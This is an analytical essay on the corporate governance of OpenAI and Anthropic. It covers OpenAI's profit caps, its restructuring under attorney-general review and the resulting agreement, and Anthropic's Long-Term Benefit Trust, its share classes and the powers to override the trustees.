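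Critics said the nonprofit had given up far too much for this. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit had held most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion, counting the nonprofit's own claim. He added that outsiders could not tell what "significant" additional equity meant. The calculations support him on the direction of the transfer at the time, if K had not grown much beyond Schizer's figure. They do not show that the nonprofit could have kept its old claim and still attracted the same investment.

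### What a cap leaves alone

A cap determines who gets money but gives no one a say in whether the company releases a model, how long it tests it first, or whether it works with the military. The nonprofit's board would have had the same authority over those decisions if the multiple had been five or 500. The warning to investors that the mission came first was also separate from the cap.

A cap can still influence decisions indirectly, by weakening the profit motive. An investor who has reached the cap gains nothing from further profit and has less reason to object if the company gives some up for safety. Until then, the investor wants growth as much as any shareholder does. During the November 2023 crisis, OpenAI's valuation of about $86 billion was less than a third of the $275 billion in capped claims. The cap was too high to make the employees or Microsoft indifferent to the company's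 fate. It also left the nonprofit with an interest in growth, since the nonprofit stood to receive all profit above the cap.

The caps were also contract terms that OpenAI and its investors could renegotiate without an outside vote, as they did in 2023. The public had no direct claim on the money. Under both the cap and the new shares, the nonprofit's directors decide how to spend it. Orson Aguilar, who leads a coalition of nonprofits critical of the restructuring, asked whether the Foundation was "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". If the same profits were taxed instead, elected legislators would decide how to spend the revenue.

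## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's mission lock limits investors' control of the board but not their returns. Five trustees with no financial stake in the company elect most of its directors. Anthropic announced the arrangement in September 2023 and has changed it substantially since, most of all before it listed on the stock market in November 2026.

### The 2023 design

The Trust began as a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that Anthropic wrote into the documents for its Series A, an early funding round, in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, so Anthropic used the time to have lawyers look for weaknesses in the plan. Anthropic eventually settled on a purpose trust under Delaware law.

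When Anthropic closed its Series C round, it created Class T shares for the Trust alone, which let the trustees elect and remove some of the directors. According to Morley, Berger and Simmerman's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the Trust would elect one of the company's five directors at first, then two, and finally three. Each step depended on how much time had passed or how much money Anthropic had raised, but the Trust would get its majority within four years in any case. All three writers were Anthropic's outside lawyers on the project, so they are well informed but not neutral. Anthropic also gave its newer investors a board seat.

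PBC status left Anthropic's directors accountable only to shareholders, so the company added what it called "a different kind of stockholder", one that would judge directors by more than the share price.

Anthropic did not expect the trustees to interfere in everyday business. It argued that commercial success and safety usually go together, because safety research requires the most advanced models, which cost a lot to build. It meant the Trust for extreme cases in which the two conflict. Its example was a company tempted to be first to market when it should be checking a new model for catastrophic risks or protecting it from theft by foreign governments.

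The phase-in was meant to give Anthropic time to correct an untested design, and to keep decision-making simple while the company was small and its effects on society were limited. Anthropic called the Trust an experiment that it was not yet ready to recommend to others.

### Who the trustees are and who appoints them

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, became chair. The others were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, a research institute; Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation; Kanika Bahl of the development charity Evidence Action; and Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures US, a charity that hosted effective altruism projects.

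Since then the trustees have chosen their own colleagues. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), they do so by majority vote and serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. OpenAI's nonprofit directors also chose one another, but they were in charge of the business, while Anthropic's trustees only choose the people in charge of it.

Anthropic can give its views on new trustees but can't vote on their appointment. Under the 2023 terms, the trustees had to consult the company's directors and chief executive before appointing anyone. Now they must give advance notice to the board's nominating and governance committee, whose members include Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder. Stock exchange rules normally require independent directors to handle nominations, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that Anthropic is exempt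 because the Trust controls its board. The Trust's control of the board therefore allows a founder to serve on the committee that is notified before new trustees are appointed.

The trustees have often been slow to fill seats. Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano the following April, and *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, a 2024 online post, criticized the Trust for replacing neither. The Trust had also left a seat on the company's board empty. According to Anthropic, Bahl and Robinson left in January 2026, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July.

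Cuéllar stayed for only about seven months. In August he became Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee. But trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, and a well-paid position there is a financial interest even if it comes later. A rule against hiring trustees for a few years after they leave would deal with this.

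The physicist Christopher Stubbs took one of the two empty seats in October. The other was still vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus, the document that describes a company to people buying its shares. The four trustees are Shah, Bernanke, Stubbs and Richard Fontaine, who leads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Only Shah has been a trustee since 2023.

The Trust's membership has shifted from people in AI safety and effective altruism towards senior figures from public life. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed the day before the company priced its shares, still lists AI safety first among the trustees' areas of expertise, but none of the four trustees made a career in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

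Favoring institutional experience over technical expertise may be a reasonable choice. The trustees' main job is to choose directors, and people who have run large institutions may do that better than researchers would. Bernanke and Fontaine would also be harder for the company to dismiss in a public dispute than the head of a small research group. But the Trust exists for the rare occasion when the company wants to release a model despite its danger. The trustees would then need to judge technical evidence, and without a specialist among them, they would have to rely on Anthropic's staff or outside advisers.

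### What the Trust can do and what it has done

The Trust's main power is to elect and remove directors. It also receives advance notice of certain major steps, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else and the transfer of a majority of the shares, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the Trust as able to block important decisions. As loops reads the charter in force that October, the Trust could do so only through the directors it had elected. Advance notice is therefore useful only if those directors agree with the trustees and can outvote the others.

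A separate agreement also entitles the trustees to request any information from the company that is reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse if a request would expose customers' confidential information or cost far more than it was worth. Such an agreement would have been useful to OpenAI's directors, who learned about ChatGPT from Twitter, although trustees still have to know that something is happening before they can ask about it.

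Sources disagree about when the Trust got its majority. In October 2026 Kahn still described it as coming "eventually". But Zinner dates the Trust's right to elect four of seven directors to February 2026, under the charter Anthropic had as a private company, and loops's seat-by-seat count supports this. February is therefore the better date for the present arrangement. It is more than a year before the deadline Anthropic had set.

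The Trust had the right to elect a majority of the board but did not always use it. Jay Kreps, who held one of the Trust's four seats, resigned in May 2026, and the Trust had not replaced him by 7 October. Of the six remaining directors, the Trust had elected three: Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. Ordinary shareholders had elected Daniela Amodei and her brother Dario, the chief executive, and investors with preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi. If the board split three to three, the charter let the chief executive break the tie, unless he had a conflict of interest. So for about five months, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, the Trust's directors could not have outvoted the founders and the investors' director. The trustees could have changed this at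 any time by electing a fourth director.

The Trust's appointees have some responsibility for safety. Narasimhan and Liddell made up the board's safety and risk committee when Anthropic filed to go public. Trustees also advise the company's leaders on major decisions, especially about AI's risks. But there is no publicly known case of the Trust stopping or delaying a model's release. It is also unclear what part, if any, the trustees played when Anthropic changed its safety policy in February 2026.

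This silence is weak evidence either way. Trustees don't vote on releases, and managers who expect directors to object may drop a plan before anyone records a disagreement. But a Trust that never influenced anything would look much the same from outside. The trustees contributed a two-page commentary to the 2026 Public Benefit Report, in which Anthropic (2026) promises "an honest accounting" of its work every year. That goes beyond Delaware's requirements, but the company publishes the report itself. Outsiders could judge the Trust better if the trustees published their own account of which decisions they had examined and where they had disagreed with management.

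### Share classes at the listing

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, and trading was due to start on the Nasdaq the next day (Anthropic, 2026). By then the company had five classes of common stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | One per share, but never more than 49.9 percent of the general vote in total | Yes |
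| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1 percent of the general vote | No |
| T | The Trust (one share) | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| N | Large business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |

Shareholders decide almost everything by general vote, including the election of the three directors the Trust does not choose. The Class F share carries a majority of that vote by itself, so the founders pick all three. Zinner notes that one of the Trust's four seats has an additional approval requirement, so the trustees are not entirely free to choose who fills it.

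The founders' special share was a late addition. In August 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* described a plan to protect the founders from outside shareholders' pressure and reported that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes. A month later, the same publication's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking its shareholders to approve the change. In its filing, Anthropic justified the share by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

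The new arrangement addresses a real problem. All seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their Anthropic equity, and with ordinary shares they would lose votes as they gave. Lichtenberg calculates that each founder could now give away 98 percent and still have a say over the controlling vote. Issuing new shares cannot dilute that vote either. However, the arrangement leaves public shareholders with little power, and Anthropic warned them that they generally could not affect any vote "regardless of how they vote".

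If most of the founders cannot agree, the Class F share follows the public's vote. For example, if Class A votes split 60 to 40 in favour of a proposal, the founders' 50.1 percent splits the same way, and the proposal wins by 60 to 40. The share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained in their company for 90 days. After that, the board will split into three groups of directors serving staggered three-year terms, so that no single election can replace them all.

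Class N shares address a different danger, the voting power of large corporate shareholders. After the listing, but before the underwriters took up their extra shares, Amazon owned 14.6 percent of Anthropic and Google owned 13.4 percent. With ordinary votes, the two would have been a powerful bloc. Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of Class N shares alongside the public sale.

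Anthropic still depends on these companies, although they no longer have votes. It has committed to spending roughly $900 billion over multiple years, nearly all on computing power and infrastructure, and some of its suppliers also finance it. Google could make part of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue, and the chipmaker Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes instead of cash for equipment rent, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). If the board held back a profitable model for safety, Anthropic might miss a revenue target and lose funding when it most needed it. Zinner cautions that these contracts do not prove that any supplier has used them to apply pressure. But Microsoft's money gave it considerable influence over OpenAI in November 2023, even though it also had no right to appoint directors. Anthropic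 is in a stronger position than OpenAI was then, because it has several suppliers and expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales.

### Who can override the Trust

The 2023 design allowed major changes to the Trust in three ways. The trustees and the shareholders could agree on them. The trustees and the company's directors could also agree on them, but only until the Trust had the power to elect a majority of the board. Without that limit, trustees could have elected friendly directors and then rewritten their own powers with those directors' consent. Finally, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could make changes without the trustees' consent.

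Anthropic called this last route a "failsafe". It wanted a lock that was hard to undo, but doubted that anyone could get such a new design right at the first attempt. The required supermajority would rise as the Trust gained power, because Anthropic would have had more time to find mistakes and the stakes would be higher.

Anthropic's announcement did not give the figures, but Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2026) puts the threshold at 75 percent of the voting power until November 2025, not counting the Trust's own shares or non-voting preferred stock. An alternative based on majorities among the founders' stock and the preferred stock let the founders and the main investors act together even if many other shareholders disagreed.

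In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of AI companies' safety practices, worried about the lack of public detail about the Trust. He noted that only three public sources described it. Anthropic had disclosed that shareholders could strip the trustees of their power, but not how many shareholders it would take. If a few large investors held enough votes, the trustees could never defy them without risking the Trust itself.

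Stein-Perlman was also puzzled that the company and some of its shareholders could "enforce" the Trust. An enforcer can only sue the trustees and has no general right to make their decisions for them, so this power was a less serious concern than the override.

The trust agreement stayed secret until shortly before Anthropic's listing. On 7 October 2026 loops found nothing in the company's charter that let other shareholders override the Trust. The charter allowed Class T stock to be converted into ordinary shares, but only with the Trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes. Any override therefore had to be in the trust agreement. On 26 October Anthropic published that agreement and an agreement with the founders among the exhibits to its application to sell shares. For three years it had presented the Trust as a safeguard for humanity without publishing the terms that determined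 how strong the safeguard was. The listing probably did more for openness here than the Trust's public purpose had done, because securities law requires a company going public to file its important documents.

The power to override the Trust has also changed hands. In June 2026 a supermajority of investors could still end the Trust, which the law professor Jesse Fried considers an advantage over OpenAI's structure, as Fortune (2026) reports. Mowshowitz finds that under the new structure, the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. This is evidently one of the "limited matters" on which Class E stock carries votes.

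On this account the founders cannot do it alone. They have roughly 57 percent of the general vote, enough to win any ordinary vote, but they would still need the employees' consent. Their special share gives them 50.1 percent. The rest comes from the roughly 1.7 billion Class A shares they own between them. Anthropic has roughly 17 billion shares in total, and at least a third are non-voting Class N, so the founders own around 14 percent of the Class A stock, which adds about 7 points.

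Employees cannot overrule the Trust by themselves either. Whatever proportion of them must agree, they need the founders to join them, and they forfeit their Class E stock if they go to work for a rival.

Outside shareholders have much less power than before. Even voting together, they would have only about 43 percent of the general vote, far short of the old 75 percent threshold. The founders could reach that threshold by winning over about two-fifths of the others. An investor could buy shares from Amazon and Google, since Class N stock generally converts to voting Class A stock when an unrelated buyer acquires it, but Class A as a whole would still have only 49.9 percent of the vote. This prevents what may have been the worst danger under the old rules, that a buyer would accumulate enough shares to abolish the Trust and then run the company purely for profit.

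The trustees could also agree to change the Trust's powers. Under the 2023 rules, such a change needed only their agreement and the shareholders' consent, and the founders now control the general shareholder vote. If those rules still apply, trustees who were close to the founders could give up much of the Trust's power even if every other shareholder objected, so it matters a good deal who chooses the trustees.

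The new override is clearly an improvement if the Trust is meant to restrain investors, because outsiders can no longer remove the Trust. The founders have committed most of their wealth to charity and have less reason than most shareholders to maximize profit. But if the Trust is meant to restrain the founders, who might be overconfident or unwilling to fall behind in a race, the problem is that they are one of the two groups whose consent is needed to override it.

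Suppose the Trust's four directors voted to dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive because he insisted on releasing a model they thought unsafe. The founders could not remove those directors, since ordinarily only the Trust can. But they could keep him on the board through the three seats they control, and they could ask employees to help them change the Trust. Employees would then have a legal way to restore him as chief executive without resigning, whereas OpenAI's staff had no vote in November 2023 and had to threaten to leave.

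The employees are thus the main check on the founders' use of the override, and OpenAI's experience suggests they may not be a reliable one. Nearly all its staff sided with the chief executive, partly because they had money at stake. Class E stock has no monetary value, but employees who also own ordinary shares would still care about the share price. But many people joined Anthropic because of its stated concern for safety, and they might refuse to back the founders if the trustees explained themselves better than OpenAI's directors did.

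Calling the Trust "powerless" is therefore too strong. It can elect a majority of the board, and no outside investor can take that power away. But it can defy the founders only as long as enough employees are willing to let it. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic for the foreseeable future and the Trust to take over once enough founders have left.

Anthropic has also planned for the loss of the Class T share. Even if the share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit. This offers little protection, because a PBC's balancing duty is loose.

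### Who can make the trustees act

If the trustees are passive, nobody needs to override them. They could leave board seats empty, reappoint directors who never question management, or fail to ask for information, and the Trust would remain legally intact.

Morley and colleagues say the one-year terms hold trustees accountable, because trustees must regularly face their peers' judgment. That may help if one trustee is idle, but it helps little if all of them are. The trust agreement they describe also lets the company enforce the Trust, as well as groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough.

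Neither the company nor its shareholders are well suited to enforcing the trustees' duties to the public. The company acts through its board, and the trustees elect most of the board, so most directors would have to sue the people who elected them. Shareholders are more independent, but their usual complaint would be that the trustees had cost them money, and they would have little reason to sue trustees for being too lenient about a dangerous model. The Trust exists for the people such a model might harm, yet they have no part in choosing the trustees or enforcing their duties.

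## OpenAI's 2024–2025 restructuring and the attorneys general

OpenAI's nonprofit is a charity, whereas Anthropic's Trust is a private arrangement that no public official supervises as a charity. When the nonprofit's leaders decided in 2024 to end its control of the business, they had to consider how the attorneys general of Delaware and California would respond, since either could take them to court.

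### Why two states had a say

OpenAI was incorporated as a nonprofit in Delaware in 2015. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Attorney General Kathy Jennings was therefore acting on behalf of people worldwide, although she was elected only by voters in Delaware, a state of about a million people.

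California's authority comes from the charity's presence in the state. California Government Code section 12598 gives the attorney general "primary responsibility" for supervising charitable trusts in the state and protecting charitable assets. The same body of law covers out-of-state charities that do business or hold property in California, where OpenAI has always had its headquarters. The statute also mentions "public benefit corporations", but in California that term means a kind of nonprofit. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, had no comparable authority over a for-profit PBC.

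Charity law therefore gave both attorneys general influence over OpenAI's business only because a charity controlled it, and they would lose most of that influence if the nonprofit lost control.

California and Delaware never settled which of them had primary authority over OpenAI's charitable assets. They worked together and neither sued, so no court had to decide. *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), which a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations sent to California Attorney General Rob Bonta in April 2025, conceded that Delaware law governs a Delaware nonprofit's internal affairs, such as its bylaws and meetings. But it argued that California had the closer connection to the assets because the nonprofit had built them up there. OpenAI's lawyers declined to argue the point while they were cooperating with both attorneys general.

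### What the attorneys general could have done in court

Bonta could question people under oath, demand documents, and suspend or revoke the nonprofit's registration. He could also sue to make the nonprofit keep to its purpose. In such a case the state can recover its legal costs from the charity and from individual defendants, but it may have to pay the charity's costs if the judge finds the suit frivolous. Under *California Government Code section 12591*, no court may change or end a charitable trust unless the attorney general is a party to the case, so OpenAI could not have asked a judge to loosen such a trust without involving him.

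Jennings could enforce the duties of the nonprofit's directors, which are stricter than those of ordinary directors. *An Open Letter* (2025), from the Not For Private Gain coalition of academics, advocacy groups and former OpenAI employees, relied on the Delaware Supreme Court's 1991 decision in *Oberly v. Kirby*. The court held that people who control a charity with a limited purpose have a "special duty" to advance that purpose and protect the charity's assets. On the coalition's reading, a transaction that clearly threatens the purpose does not bind the charity, even if directors with no personal stake approved it. The business judgment rule would normally protect a similar decision by an ordinary company's board.

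Neither attorney general could be sure of winning. OpenAI would have replied that it needed the restructuring to raise the money its mission required, and judges might have hesitated to overrule the directors on that question. But a lawsuit could have hurt OpenAI even if the state eventually lost, because investors had made large sums conditional on a prompt restructuring. This gave the attorneys general a strong bargaining position.

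### The plan to end nonprofit control

Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, after news of the plan came out. On 27 December, OpenAI published an outline in which a new PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would hire its own staff and do charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. The nonprofit would get shares in the PBC, reportedly worth about $30 billion, but no control over it. Business Standard reported that within days Jennings told the federal court hearing Musk's lawsuit that she was reviewing the changes.

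Musk tried to stop the plan in several ways. In February 2025 he led a group that offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, which Altman immediately rejected. In March a federal judge refused to block the restructuring before trial. In April, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025), Bonta denied Musk "relator status", which would have let him sue on the state's behalf. After that, the attorneys general were best placed to stop the plan quickly.

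The two main groups of objectors wanted different things from the attorneys general. The April petitioners asked Bonta to halt the restructuring, establish what OpenAI's charitable assets were worth, and have them moved to one or more nonprofits with independent boards. Their model was the 1990s, when nonprofit health providers converted to for-profit companies and California regulators demanded that the full value of the charitable assets go to independent foundations. In their view, the November 2023 crisis had already shown that the existing board could not protect OpenAI's charitable assets.

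The coalition Not For Private Gain wanted the nonprofit to stay in charge of the business. The signatories of its 17 April letter to both attorneys general included ten former OpenAI employees and three Nobel laureates: the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. The coalition pointed out that the nonprofit's legal purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, and that building AGI is only one means to that end. It therefore argued that a stronger competitive position was not enough to justify the restructuring, and that OpenAI also had to show that the restructuring would help the mission more than harm it.

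The coalition argued that no price could make up for the loss of control. It compared the plan to a nonprofit, founded to make nuclear technology safe, selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works. The nonprofit could never regain the same influence through grants, however large. This argument is strong against the December plan, since OpenAI proposed to spend the money mostly on causes unrelated to AGI. It would be weaker if the nonprofit was already losing control, as the petitioners believed, because a charity that cannot use its control might do better to sell it.

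OpenAI's published reason for removing the nonprofit's control was that the existing structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission". The coalition replied that directors could already consider investors' interests whenever this helped the mission, but could not favor investors at the mission's expense. It also noted that investors had complained about OpenAI's unfamiliar capped returns, and that OpenAI had never explained why removing the caps required removing the nonprofit's control.

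### The reversal of May 2025

On 5 May OpenAI said it would still drop the caps but the nonprofit would keep control. OpenAI (2025) attributed the decision to "hearing from civic leaders" and to discussions with the offices of the two attorneys general. Jennings also said that the change followed "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta.

There is little reason to doubt that the attorneys general mattered, even though OpenAI had a reason to flatter them while they were still reviewing its plans. They were the only people named in either account who could have sued on the public's behalf. OpenAI may have had other motives too. In February the Financial Times had reported that it was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defence against a hostile takeover by Musk. Such rights protect whoever controls the nonprofit's board from unwelcome shareholders, however the board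 uses its votes.

The announcement did not specify what "control" would involve. Not For Private Gain (2025) warned in a follow-up letter that the right to elect the PBC's directors would not be enough. Under the old structure, the company's operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit and the nonprofit managed the company directly. Under Delaware's default rules, a PBC's directors must balance the mission against shareholders' financial interests, no matter who elects them. If the nonprofit dismissed directors for putting profit first, their successors would have the same duty and might feel bound to make the same choice.

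The coalition therefore asked that the PBC's charter make the mission the directors' primary duty. It also asked that the nonprofit keep its old powers, including the power to fire executives, or that OpenAI create an equally strong and independent means of enforcement.

OpenAI's lawyers answered the April petition in a letter to Bonta on 15 May. The letter, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), objected even to the word "conversion", since the nonprofit would remain a nonprofit and stay in control. The lawyers complained that the petitioners wanted to block "a restructuring that is not being contemplated". That was correct on 15 May, but when the petitioners wrote on 9 April, OpenAI's published plan was still to end nonprofit control.

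The lawyers also denied that anyone had diverted charitable assets. They said the nonprofit had transferred property to the new business in 2019 in return for a stake that was fair according to an independent valuation, and that nobody had taken its main assets, which were now its financial claims on the business. The lawyers compared OpenAI to Mozilla, whose nonprofit foundation owns the for-profit company behind the Firefox browser. They also said that in the health-care precedents, California had relied on a special statute that did not apply to OpenAI.

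Much of this disagreement depends on whether control counts as a charitable asset. If only financial claims count, OpenAI's answer is persuasive, at least for the period before it gave up the profit caps. But the petitioners argued that the 2019 transfer had been lawful only because the nonprofit kept control of the transferred assets. On that view, a nonprofit that could not exercise its control was failing to protect its property even while its financial claims stayed intact. In its letter, OpenAI addressed the events of November 2023 by saying that the nonprofit had "emerged stronger than ever", with more independent directors and a stricter conflict-of-interest policy.

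### From promises to an agreement

The letter of 15 May records what OpenAI was already offering, so it helps show what the attorneys general won over the following five months. Under that offer, the nonprofit would have the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors, could remove them at any time, and would have a right of consent over changes to the mission and any sale of the company. But those directors would balance the three interests listed in Delaware law, and the letter contained no commitments about vetoing releases, separating the two boards or notifying the states of later changes.

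| | OpenAI's plan, December 2024 | OpenAI's letter, May 2025 | The 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing PBC directors | No special role for the nonprofit | Nonprofit alone appoints | The Foundation alone appoints |
| Directors' duty on safety | Balance mission and profit | Balance mission and profit | Consider only the mission |
| Nonprofit's veto over releases | None | No commitment | Held by the Safety and Security Committee |
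| Directors who serve only the nonprofit | Not specified | No commitment | Two within a year |
| Notice to the attorney general | Not specified | No commitment | 21 days for listed changes |

OpenAI gave formal notice of the restructuring on 10 and 13 October 2025. Bonta's office signed the agreement on 27 October, and OpenAI completed the restructuring the next day. Bonta said the investigation had lasted a year and a half, in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement, reproduced in MLex's *OpenAI announces public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC* (2025), that it had made "several changes" as a result of the discussions.

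### Appointment

The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) ties the Foundation's control to a class of PBC shares called Class N. (They are unrelated to Anthropic's Class N shares.) While the Foundation holds these shares, its board alone appoints the PBC's directors. The PBC also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its public benefit provisions, sell itself or its material assets, issue more Class N shares, or, with some exceptions for acquisitions, give other shares a vote on directors.

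The Foundation can also remove directors, but the agreement does not call this power "sole". Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) attributes this omission to the PBC's charter, which lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

Removing a director against the Foundation's wishes would be hard. If every share counts equally and the Foundation votes its 26 percent against removal, the other shareholders need about 90 percent of their own votes to reach two-thirds of the total, which they could not do without Microsoft. They also could not choose the replacement, because only the Foundation appoints directors. But the threat of removal may still matter to a director considering a decision that investors would dislike, and it grows as the Foundation's stake shrinks.

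Dismissing the chief executive has become harder. In November 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors could do it. The PBC's bylaws of October 2025 require two-thirds of its nonemployee directors, according to Schizer's analysis for Musk's side, which Shopifreaks reported. If five of nine such directors wanted a new chief executive, they would be one vote short. If they also had enough votes on the Foundation's board, they could use its power of removal to replace one of the other four and then vote again. The Foundation could therefore still force the dismissal, but having to replace directors first would give the chief executive's allies time to organise. The 2025 agreement has no term on dismissing the chief executive.

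### Priority for the mission

On "safety and security issues", the PBC's directors may consider only the mission and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or ...". Directors of an ordinary PBC must balance stockholders' interests with other interests. Under OpenAI's rule, directors do not have to weigh lost revenue when they delay a dangerous model, and they cannot defend approving one by pointing to investors' needs. OpenAI put the rule in the public-benefit article of the PBC's charter, which it cannot amend without the Foundation's approval.

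The usual balancing applies to every other subject. The old operating agreement put the mission first in everything, so the directors' duty to the mission is now narrower than before the restructuring. Not For Private Gain criticized the new rule for not explicitly covering areas such as lobbying, where a company's profits and the public's safety can easily conflict. The agreement also leaves "safety and security" largely undefined. The term covers everything that members of the Safety and Security Committee do in that role, but other cases are less clear. A decision to release a companion chatbot quickly could count as a safety issue or as ordinary product strategy, and the PBC's directors would usually be the first to decide which.

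The PBC must also have the same mission as the Foundation and publish the OpenAI Charter as the principles it will follow. A lawyer in Jennings's office called the Charter requirement "one of the key concessions", because the Charter includes the promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that is close to AGI. The coalition welcomed the requirement but noted that OpenAI had not put the promise in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, which would have made it legally binding on the company.

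### The committee's veto

The Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It can do this even when a model meets the risk thresholds for release, so the company cannot prevent a halt by setting lenient thresholds. A contract between the Foundation and the PBC must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security.

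This is the strongest power in the agreement and the hardest for outsiders to assess. The committee's authority comes from a resolution the nonprofit's board passed on 15 September 2024, which OpenAI had not published when the coalition wrote its assessment. The agreement quotes one phrase from the resolution and otherwise refers to "current practice". Bonta is entitled to a copy of the contract between the Foundation and the PBC, but the agreement does not require OpenAI to publish it.

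The agreement also doesn't guarantee the committee any staff or budget. Its members are part-time directors overseeing a company with thousands of employees, and the coalition thought they would need full-time staff and outside experts. The coalition also worried about the Foundation's warrant, which pays off only if the share price rises steeply by 2040. A committee of the Foundation's board might hesitate to slow the company down if delay could cost the Foundation a large sum. The mission-only rule forbids the committee to consider shareholders' profits, but a director could reason that money for the Foundation serves the mission.

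### Separation

The committee's chair must sit on the Foundation's board but not on the PBC's. The agreement names Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, as the first chair. Kolter may attend all meetings of the PBC's board and its committees, and he receives the information its directors regularly get, plus anything else they receive on safety. These rights address the old board's dependence on insiders for information.

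At the start, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also serve on the PBC's board. Within a year, at least one more director had to serve only on the Foundation's board, but everyone else could serve on both. Directors on both boards could therefore appoint themselves to the PBC's board, judge their own performance there and decide whether to keep their seats. The other members of the Safety and Security Committee may also be PBC directors, and the agreement does not give the committee's chair an individual veto.

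The agreement relies on training and on independence from management instead of fuller separation. Directors who serve on both boards must take an annual course, taught by outside lawyers and the PBC's chief compliance officer, on the different duties they owe to each. Most of the PBC's directors must be independent, which excludes employees and anyone with a relationship that could compromise their judgment, but the PBC's board decides who meets that test. Not For Private Gain had already raised concerns that OpenAI treated some directors as independent despite their ties to it through other businesses.

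### Oversight by the state

Members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to meet with the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior PBC managers must be available to meet with it every quarter. OpenAI must give the office timely information about its operations and its progress towards the mission. The PBC must publish a report on that progress at least once a year, which Delaware law does not require of other PBCs.

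The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of four changes:

- a change of control of the PBC
- a change to the PBC's mission
- a charter amendment that ends the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors or materially reduces its other Class N rights
- a move of either organisation's headquarters out of California

The notice period does not start until the notice includes all the material facts. The attorney general's office may hire experts to examine the proposal, and the Foundation must pay their reasonable costs. If the attorney general and OpenAI disagree about the agreement, the Superior Court in San Francisco decides. Neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent.

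In return, Bonta promised not to object to the restructuring. His promise depended on the accuracy of what OpenAI had told him, including its claim that the terms were financially fair to the nonprofit. He expressly reserved all his other rights. The agreement sets no penalty for a breach, so he would have to ask a judge for a remedy.

Before the restructuring, the nonprofit managed the whole business, and the attorneys general could in principle question almost anything it did. Their authority now covers less of the business. But they had seldom used their broader authority openly, and regular meetings and specific promises are easier to enforce than a general duty to benefit humanity. *Not For Private Gain* suggested that oversight might therefore increase in practice.

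### Whether the Foundation can give up its shares

The Foundation can give up its control of the PBC by relinquishing its Class N shares. Under the agreement, that decision, "if ever, is in the control of the NFP Board", the Foundation's own directors. The Foundation keeps its power to appoint the PBC's directors and its right to approve charter changes only while it holds those shares. If it gave them up, the PBC could ask its ordinary shareholders to remove the mission-only rule.

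The attorney general would probably learn in advance of any plan to surrender the shares. The four listed changes do not explicitly include a surrender, but it would be hard to call it anything other than a change of control, since the Foundation's control comes from those shares. Bonta or a successor could then argue in court that the directors were betraying the charity's purpose, and *Oberly* would support that argument. The directors would reply that the state had recognised their right to decide in a signed document.

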